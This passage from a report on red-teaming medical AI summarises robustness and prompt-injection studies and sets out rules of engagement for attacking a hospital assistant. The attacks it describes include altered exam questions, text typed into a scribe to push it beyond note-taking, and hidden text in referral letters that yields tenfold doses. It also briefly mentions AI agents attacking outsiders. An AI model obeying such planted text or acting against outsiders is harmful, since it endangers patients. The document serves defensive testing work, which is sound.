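The robustness test used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86% on the original questions and 80% when the instructions allowed for more than one correct option. The researchers then gave the attacking agent up to five rounds to alter each of 100 questions that a model had answered correctly. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, still failed on 69% of them. Pan and colleagues call the difference between ordinary scores and reliability under attack the "Benchmarking Gap".

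The gap also appears outside multiple-choice exams. The researchers took 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, which physicians helped write, and made one targeted change to each prompt. In more than 70% of cases, each of the six best-performing models then broke a requirement it had previously met.

The agent had several rounds to defeat each question and stopped as soon as it succeeded, so these figures don't mean that a doctor would get a wrong answer 94% of the time. If the rounds were independent, a 43% chance of success in each would be enough to defeat 94% of questions within five rounds, though most models failed within three. The most effective single change to the exam questions was to reverse them, for example by asking which drug is *not* the best treatment. A model that found only some of the correct options counted as failing. Pan and colleagues rate reversing the questions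 as clinically implausible.

The attacks are more worrying when they resemble something that could easily happen in a hospital. In one, the agent changed a child's platelet count from 45,000 to an impossible 4,500,000, as a typing error might, and DeepSeek-V3 failed to flag it. In another, the agent added a claim that most colleagues favored the wrong answer.

The privacy test measured only whether the models would write an improper message, because they had no patient files to open. A model that fails it has poor judgment about privacy, but the test doesn't show whether a hospital's assistant would fetch a stranger's records.

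The researchers ran the robustness tests three times on three of the models, and the results varied by only a few percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the high failure rates. But companies have since released much stronger models, so the study is a better guide to how to test than to how today's products perform.

The fees for using the models were $33 to $42 for all four areas, apparently per model tested. A hospital could afford to repeat the testing after every update at that price. The fees don't include the time of the physicians who checked samples of the altered questions and the scores, and that time would probably cost far more.

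### An AI scribe in Britain

Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a program in which companies test products with the regulator's advice. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes TORTUS's account of an adversarial test it ran on its own software, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. The MHRA says the account does not represent its policy.

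Clinicians can type extra information into a box in the software. For each simulated consultation, TORTUS filled this box with text meant to push the software beyond note-taking, such as a request for a diagnosis and treatment plan. TORTUS did this to test two safeguards: a filter for the box and a checker that removes or corrects statements the consultation doesn't support.

TORTUS then tested the safeguards on real consultations without adding hostile text. It used a shadow version of the system that left the clinicians' notes unchanged, and its staff neither saw nor stored the patients' data. This reduced the privacy problem with shadow mode, though software still processed real conversations.

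With both safeguards off, 56% of the simulated notes and 39% of the real ones contained unsupported statements that could influence a clinical decision. Turning both on reduced these figures to 10% and 20%. The checker accounted for most of the reduction, and the filter had no significant effect in real use.

TORTUS attributes this to the rarity of deliberate attacks by real users. That is plausible, but it means the test on real consultations couldn't show whether the filter would stop an attack. The filter screens only what is typed into the box, so it wouldn't catch an instruction that a patient spoke during the consultation. TORTUS calls the typed requests prompt injection, but a patient's spoken instruction would be a truer example, because the clinician, unlike the patient, is entitled to instruct the software.

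### Who decides how bad a failure is

The workshop's organizers planned to judge its success partly by the severity of the failures, but they published error types without severity grades. When one of the 32 prompts misspelled "metamorphopsia", a distortion of vision, the model explained how caterpillars become butterflies. That counts as one failure, as does the knee replacement error, although a doctor would notice the caterpillar answer immediately and the knee replacement error could contribute to an unnecessary operation.

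TORTUS came closer to grading harm by asking whether each unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other decision. One note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although the conversation didn't support this. A doctor who relied on the note might not consider a lung disease caused by asbestos. But a language model made these judgments, partly because the project was short of time.

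Pan and colleagues also relied on software but compared its verdicts with those of physicians. Two physicians independently read 200 answers from the privacy test and disagreed on only four. The software matched their final verdict 93% of the time. The hallucination detector was less reliable, with 82% accuracy. These verdicts covered only whether an answer failed, not how much damage it could do.

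In tests for a hospital, two clinicians from the relevant specialty should grade each serious finding separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The graders could use the FDA's scale of harm to patients and add a grade for how easily staff would notice the mistake, because a believable wrong dose is more dangerous than an obviously absurd answer.

Clinicians can help test a medical AI without reading every output. NHS England, another Airlock participant, asked them to list questions that a good summary of a hospital stay should answer. A language model answers each question from the original notes and again from the summary, and a person looks at the worst mismatches. NHS England designed this method to check a change of model, but a red team could use the same questions to find out whether an attack had removed something important from the summary.

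### Rules for patients, testers and publication

| | Clinician workshop | Military pilot | Dynamic red-teaming | TORTUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Realistic cases, with no rule on real details in the paper | Fictional cases only | Exam questions and written cases | Simulated consultations, then real ones |
| Access | Accounts and a portal supplied for the event | Models with their names hidden | Mostly the companies' programming interfaces | A shadow version of the product |
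| Testers | Volunteers, credited by name | Anonymous volunteers | AI agents | The company itself |
| Judges of harm | Clinicians in each group | Not disclosed | Software, with checks by physicians | A language model |
| Published | Prompts, answers and results of the retries | Totals and a mention of bias | Data and code | Results and sample prompts |

The military's ban on real patient data is the easiest of these rules to copy. Clinicians naturally draw on cases they remember, and removing the name may not conceal the patient's identity if the disease is rare. The workshop's separate accounts are also worth copying.

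Voluntary participation is especially important in an army or a hospital, where junior staff may find it hard to refuse a request. Anonymity lets a nurse criticize a tool that management wants to buy, and organizers could still ask follow-up questions if each tester had a code number. The published accounts don't mention support for testers who read distressing material. A test of a chatbot's answers about suicide would need such support. The account from TORTUS also doesn't report whether anyone told the patients or clinicians that their consultations would be used in a test.

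Balazadeh and colleagues could publish their prompts with little risk because most were ordinary clinical questions, unlike the false notices that Mindgard released. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train their models to pass the published attacks. A hospital that uses the public tests should therefore add some private ones.

### What testers miss away from the ward

The workshop, the military pilot and the automated attacks all tested models before a hospital had connected them to its systems, so the testers couldn't find out whether an assistant had too much access to patient records or whether a hospital's own instructions made its answers worse. A wrong answer also couldn't trigger a real order or appointment.

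TORTUS found that the accuracy of its notes varied much more across real consultations than across simulated ones. It suggested that differences in sound quality, note templates and what users typed might explain this. Its simulated conversations also had fewer interruptions and less background noise than a real clinic would.

The largest gap is that none of these tests measured how often clinicians would miss an error. Clinicians at a workshop are looking for mistakes, so they may catch ones that a doctor trying to finish notes near the end of a shift would overlook. The Defense Health Agency requires a provider to review and sign every note its tool drafts, but that protects patients only if the provider reads the note carefully.

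Participants in an MHRA workshop suggested recording how long clinicians take to edit and approve each note. Somebody who approves two pages in five seconds can't have read them. A hospital could collect these times during normal work without showing anyone a false note, though a long review wouldn't prove that the clinician had caught any mistakes in the note.

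## A worked example for a hospital's AI assistant

An imaginary 400-bed hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patient records, drafts notes and proposes medication orders. A clinician must approve each order before it goes to the pharmacy. A software vendor built the assistant on another company's language model and runs it in a rented cloud account. The hospital wants an outside security firm to attack the live assistant for two weeks in February 2027.

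The rules of engagement below are an illustration, not legal advice. Rules marked "existing" appear in a published document, those marked "adapted" extend a published rule to this case, and those marked "proposal" have no direct published model.

The hospital has already attacked a copy of the assistant. *Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, which concerns the records system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also recommends starting with a copy. Many users test a close copy until developers have fixed every serious safety problem, and then a few users test the live system. FedRAMP doesn't accept a development version as a valid substitute, because such versions are rarely identical to the live one. It expects a live cloud service to be robust enough to withstand a test. A hospital can't assume that a ward full of patients would be safe during a test, so it needs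 tighter limits.

### Whose consent the test needs

The hospital can authorize attacks on its own records system and staff accounts. It can't authorize much else, because the vendor controls the hidden instructions, the filters and the cloud account, and the model belongs to its provider. The testers in Iowa were caught in a dispute between two public bodies, and this test involves four organizations.

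The cloud host's requirements are the easiest to meet. Microsoft doesn't require advance approval for penetration tests on Azure, its cloud service, but an outside firm needs explicit written authorization from the owner of the resources being tested, which Microsoft won't give on a customer's behalf. In this example the vendor rents the account, so the vendor has to sign even though the hospital is paying for the test.

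AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also lets customers run penetration tests on their own accounts without approval, but not on AWS's own services. It lists red-team exercises separately, among "simulated events" that require a request form, so the vendor should ask which category the test falls into. AWS does not support customer penetration tests of some services, including Connect Customer, its call-center service. If the assistant answered the phone through Connect Customer, the testers could not test that part.

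The model provider's consent matters most and is probably the hardest to get. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing the guardrails of Anthropic's products, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without the company's prior authorization. The policy applies to businesses that use Claude models through a cloud company and to end users of products built on Claude. It would therefore cover the vendor, the hospital's nurses and the testers.

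The same policy allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but that exception appears in the section on using Claude to attack computers, and the rule on jailbreaks doesn't include it. OpenAI's services agreement likewise bars customers from bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations. Microsoft encourages attempts to get past AI restrictions within a tester's own account, but if the assistant ran Claude on Microsoft's cloud, the testers would still need Anthropic's authorization.

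Testing without that consent could hurt people who aren't involved. Anthropic can limit or suspend access when it suspects a violation, so if the vendor serves several hospitals through one account, all of them could lose the assistant.

FedRAMP makes cloud service providers responsible for getting third parties' approval before a test. That arrangement makes sense here too, since the vendor already has a contract with the model provider. The State of California's *Security Assessment* guide includes a template letter for requesting an outside vendor's approval of a penetration test.

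A large provider may not answer such a letter, and the hospital shouldn't treat silence as consent. The testers could still do part of the work by entering a dangerous order where the model's output normally arrives and checking whether the ordering software blocks it. This doesn't involve a jailbreak, so it probably needs only the hospital's and the vendor's permission.

### Patient privacy and ethics review

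HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects information about real patients, so it doesn't cover invented ones. But testers working in a live system may see a real record by accident. The hospital should therefore sign a business associate agreement with the security firm. HIPAA requires this contract with outside companies that handle identifiable patient information on a hospital's behalf.

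Under HIPAA, a security test probably counts as part of running the hospital, which doesn't require each patient's permission. But the law generally limits access to the minimum necessary, and a test with invented patients shouldn't need any real records. If a tester sees a real record, the hospital's privacy officer has to decide whether this was a breach. If it was, the hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

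HIPAA's security rule doesn't yet specifically require penetration tests. A proposed revision would require one at least every 12 months, along with yearly written verification that business associates use certain safeguards, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* (2026) says the July date for final action is only a planning estimate. The hospital has no reason to wait for the revision, and a yearly test would be too infrequent anyway for a product whose model may change several times a year.

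An exercise to find and fix flaws in one hospital's software usually falls outside US rules on ethics review of human-subjects research. Those rules cover systematic studies of people that aim to produce generalizable knowledge. They bind federally funded research, and many hospitals apply them more widely.

Hospitals already run a similar test. In a yearly evaluation by the Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings, they enter medication orders for simulated patients to see how safely their software handles the orders. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* used the results, and a University of Utah review board exempted the study from informed consent because it used no individual patient data. *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, a study from Singapore that used only fictional patients, didn't need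 ethical approval.

The answer can change if the test is of the staff. Suppose the testers put ten times the right dose into a draft order and record which doctors approve it. Even though the patient is invented, a list of the doctors who missed the error could damage their careers. If the hospital wants to draw general conclusions from such an experiment, its ethics board should review the plan first. The February test avoids this problem because every clinician who sees its output knows about the test, but that also means the hospital won't learn how often an unsuspecting doctor would miss an error.

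| | Rule on consent and privacy | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody tests a component until its owner has given documented permission. | Existing, FedRAMP |
| 2 | The vendor gets the model provider's written consent to the accounts, dates and techniques, and completes any form the cloud host requires. | Adapted, FedRAMP and AWS |
| 3 | The hospital, vendor and provider promise not to sue the testers or suspend their accounts over anything these rules allow. | Adapted, Longpre and colleagues |
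| 4 | Testers use separate accounts with "security test" in the name. | Adapted, Microsoft |
| 5 | Each party names a contact and a backup who will answer the phone during the test. | Adapted, FedRAMP |
| 6 | The security firm signs a business associate agreement before it gets access. | Existing, HIPAA |
| 7 | The ethics board confirms in writing, before the test, whether it needs to review the plan. | Proposal |
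| 8 | Reports describe staff by role and give totals, never names. | Adapted from FedRAMP's rule for phishing tests |

The test may end early even with every signature in place, because Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack whether or not it is part of a valid test. If the testers' activity triggers an abuse notice, Microsoft advises them to reply with the customer's authorization and a description of what they were doing, so they should keep both at hand.

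### Scope by consequence

The parties can list what the assistant can do and the worst result of each action, but not every sentence that a tester might type or hide in a referral letter. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from Schellman, a firm that sells such tests, similarly recommends asking what the worst outcome would be for the particular AI system. In this example, it would be a patient receiving the wrong drug.

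The testers may use any wording to try to produce a result in the middle column below, as long as they have no reason to expect a result in the right-hand column.

| What the assistant can do | What testers may try to cause | What must not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read records | While working on one invented patient, it opens the record of another | It opens a real patient's record |
| Draft notes | It puts a false allergy or diagnosis in an invented patient's draft | The text enters a real chart, or somebody signs the note |
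| Propose orders | It proposes the wrong drug or dose for an invented patient | The order reaches a pharmacy, a nurse's task list or a bill |
| Remember earlier work | Planted text affects a later test session | Planted text affects a staff member's session |

The table is a proposal. Its second invented patient is adapted from FedRAMP, which gives testers two customer accounts so they can try to get from one into the other. With two invented patients, a tester can prove that the assistant mixes up records without exposing a real patient's data.

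Schellman also encourages testers to demonstrate the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope, which is reasonable for a shop's website. In this hospital, a wrong dose on the approval screen is enough to demonstrate the impact, because the harm it could cause if a nurse gave it is already known.

The scope also has to identify the system under test by more than its product name, so the vendor records the model version, hidden instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and freezes them for the two weeks. If a security repair can't wait, the testers pause and start a new count afterwards, because trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

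### Keeping the test away from patients and staff

Some hospitals restrict or prohibit invented patients in the live record. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *eStar Production Testing* (2022) requires prior approval for each one and prohibits ordinary users from testing in the live system, even in their own medical record. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a decision-support tool whose developers could do only limited live testing because policy barred artificial cases. A hospital with such a ban would have to change it or limit testing to a copy and shadow mode.

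The caution is understandable. *Evaluating the utility and challenges associated with “unknown” and fictional patients* (Rogers, Blau and Krasowski, 2024) counted 910 fictional patients in the live records of the University of Iowa's hospital. Such patients had set off laboratory alerts, and their orders could enter billing queues or trigger notices to public health authorities. The system also credited the laboratory director with tests on fictional patients, which briefly placed him among the institution's most productive doctors.

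The Iowa hospital now begins these patients' names with a row of Zs and uses a cartoon character as the photograph in the busiest charts. This should also help keep a rushed doctor from entering a real patient's order in a fictional chart. Patient mix-ups are common. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* describes a measure that detected over 5,000 wrong-patient orders in one year at a large medical center, all of them near misses. In one study, staff voluntarily reported an average of nine such errors per hospital in a year.

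An obvious label may spoil the test, though, if the assistant can read it. Some of the AI agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 had wrongly concluded that everything around them was simulated, and an assistant might treat "ZZZZtest" as a sign that its actions have no real consequences. The vendor can avoid this by using an ordinary name in the text it sends to the model, while staff still see the Zs and the cartoon.

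The hospital's ordering software should reject any order for an invented patient, whatever the assistant writes in the comments. In 2016 Surescripts, which carries electronic prescriptions between doctors and pharmacies, found that some prescribers had sent "test" prescriptions over the live network, in some cases just to check a patient's insurance coverage. It warned that pharmacies might not recognize them as tests and could dispense the drugs.

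Staff who don't know about the test should also not see its output. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes a new alert that ran silently in a live emergency department system for about 24 hours before clinicians could see it. The February test can use the same method to show the assistant's answers only to the testers and one informed physician.

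That physician needs paid time away from the ward, because someone caring for 20 patients can't also watch for a stray order. Six hours a day for ten days is 60 hours, a real expense but a small one compared with the harm if one wrong order is dispensed. Testers also can't switch off human approval to save time, because Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a medication recommendation, with the power to change it, before anyone acts on it.

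Deleting the six charts may not remove everything the testers planted, because the assistant may also keep text in summaries, search indexes or its own memory. Doctronic's chatbot, for example, carried a false dose from a stored note into later chats. The testers can put a unique, harmless phrase in everything they plant. Afterwards, hospital staff search every connected system for the phrase and ask the assistant about it in a new session. Any trace of the phrase proves that planted text remains, but the assistant's memory may still hold some even if staff find nothing.

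| | Rule on scope and harm | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Live testing takes place on weekdays from February 1 to 12, 2027, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. in the hospital's own time zone. | Adapted, FedRAMP |
| 10 | The vendor freezes the model version, hidden instructions, filters, tools and permissions. Any change pauses the test. | Proposal |
| 11 | Other customers' data, other people's passwords and floods of traffic are out of scope. | Existing, Microsoft |
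| 12 | Hospital IT staff create six clearly labeled patients and exclude them from billing, public health notices and research data. | Adapted, Rogers and colleagues |
| 13 | The ordering software rejects all orders for these patients. Staff check this with a harmless order every morning. | Proposal |
| 14 | An informed physician watches all live attempts and can stop the test without giving a reason. | Proposal |
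| 15 | Testers don't page staff, book appointments or contact pharmacies. | Proposal |
| 16 | The testers and hospital staff remove planted text by the end of the next working day and search for what remains. | Proposal |

If a real record appears, the testers follow Microsoft's rule to stop, report and delete. The hospital keeps its own access log, so its privacy officer can still investigate after the testers have deleted their copy. The test also stops at once in any of these cases, all of which are proposals:

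- An order gets past the block.
- Test text appears in a real chart or on the screen of someone who doesn't know about the test.
- The assistant slows down or fails for ordinary users.
- The physician has to leave, or the monitoring stops working.

The testers then leave everything as it is and phone the hospital's contact. They resume testing only after the contact and the physician agree in writing that it is safe.

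### How little a clean run proves

Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous order in a fraction *p* of ordinary conversations. The chance that it proposes none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers observe none, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

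| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 conversations at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single clean run therefore rules out almost nothing. Even after 300 clean runs, the assistant could still be making dangerous proposals in 1% of conversations, or 100 in every 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test hasn't shown that. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

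The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 300 times measures the failure rate for that question only. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each, and the result depends mostly on the question, the test is closer to 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The hospital should use many different invented cases, in roughly the proportions that occur on its wards, and start a new session for each.

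This arithmetic doesn't limit what a determined attacker can do. An attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt, rather than picking conversations at random. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 makes the assistant propose a lethal dose every time. Testers running 3,000 random trials have only a 3% chance of including it, but an attacker who works it out can put it in every referral letter. The altered exam questions in Pan and colleagues' study show how much such adaptation matters.

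An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, even without learning from earlier attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. An assistant whose failure rate looks tolerable when well-meaning doctors use it may therefore offer almost no protection against someone who can keep trying.

We propose that the hospital report the two kinds of test separately. To test ordinary use, the firm runs 3,000 varied cases on the copy and 300 on the live assistant, about 30 a day. Clinicians grade every suspected failure and a random sample of the answers that seemed safe. Finding no failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.1% for the copy and a looser bound of 1% for the live assistant.

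For attacks, the firm reports how many hours its testers spent, what they knew about the system, how many attempts they made and how often their best method worked. A result such as "two specialists found no way through in 80 hours" is useful, but it isn't a failure rate.

The strongest test of the order block bypasses the model. The testers assume that an attacker already controls the assistant, and they send the worst orders they can devise straight to the ordering software, using the invented patients. Ordinary software that enforces a fixed dose limit should reject the same excessive dose every time, so repeating an order matters less than trying different drugs, units and routes. The blanket block on invented patients would hide whether the dose limits work, so the staff turn it off in the copy during this test but leave it on in the live system.

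### A timetable for findings

FedRAMP requires testers to tell named senior officials about critical, high-impact vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them. It doesn't give a timetable for less serious findings, so everything in the table below except the immediate call is a proposal. The 60-day limit for serious flaws comes from the FDA's conditions for medical devices.

| Severity | Example | Who hears, and when | Protection and repair |
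| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | An order gets past the block, or a real record leaks | Hospital and vendor by phone at once, model provider within 24 hours, the vendor's other hospitals within 24 hours if they may be exposed | Switch off the affected function that day, and keep it off until it passes a retest |
| Serious | Hidden text puts ten times the right dose on the approval screen | Hospital and vendor the same day, provider within three days, other hospitals within seven | Limit the function within three days and repair it within 60 |
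| Moderate | A draft note contains a false statement that a clinician would probably notice | Hospital and vendor within five working days, provider if the model seems to be at fault | Repair within 90 days |
| Minor | The assistant reveals harmless hidden instructions | Everyone concerned, in the final report | Repair in a later release, or record why not |

Two clinicians set the severity of each finding, and the vendor can object but can't lower it alone. Each finding goes out on a standard flaw report with the number of attempts and failures. If a flaw could already have affected real patients, the hospital searches its past orders and notes for the same error. Any doctor whose patient may be in danger hears about it immediately, even if the technical investigation has barely started.

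The vendor might object that telling other hospitals within a week risks a leak before the repair is ready. It can limit that risk by advising them to turn off order proposals from referral letters, which is enough to protect patients, without revealing how to write the hidden text.

To check a repair, the testers need to repeat the attack enough times that it would probably succeed again if nothing had changed. The 3/*n* rule gives a minimum of three divided by the attack's old success rate. An attack that worked 5% of the time needs 60 attempts without a success, and one that worked 1% of the time needs 300. The testers should also try new wordings, because a filter that blocks only the reported sentence would pass this check.

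FedRAMP requires a new penetration test at least every 12 months. The proposed hospital rules add a retest whenever the model, hidden instructions, filters, tools or permissions change. The vendor first runs every previously successful attack and 300 ordinary cases on the copy. A new tool or wider access to records also requires a short live test with new consents, since those from February have expired. If the provider replaces the model without warning, the assistant can keep summarizing records under normal review, but it stops proposing orders until it passes the retest.

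The hospital publishes its results by May 13, 2027, 90 days after the test ends, even if the vendor hasn't repaired everything. It names the product and model version and gives the dates, the number of trials and failures, the severity of each flaw and the state of the repairs. It also lists what nobody tested, such as how often an unsuspecting doctor would approve a wrong dose. FedRAMP requires testers to mask sensitive data in their reports and leave out readable passwords, and the hospital applies the same care to information about patients and staff.

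Working attack text stays private while it could still harm someone. The vendor gets two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft. It can add a reply but has no veto. If a serious flaw is still unfixed on May 13, the hospital describes the danger and the temporary protection but withholds the attack method.
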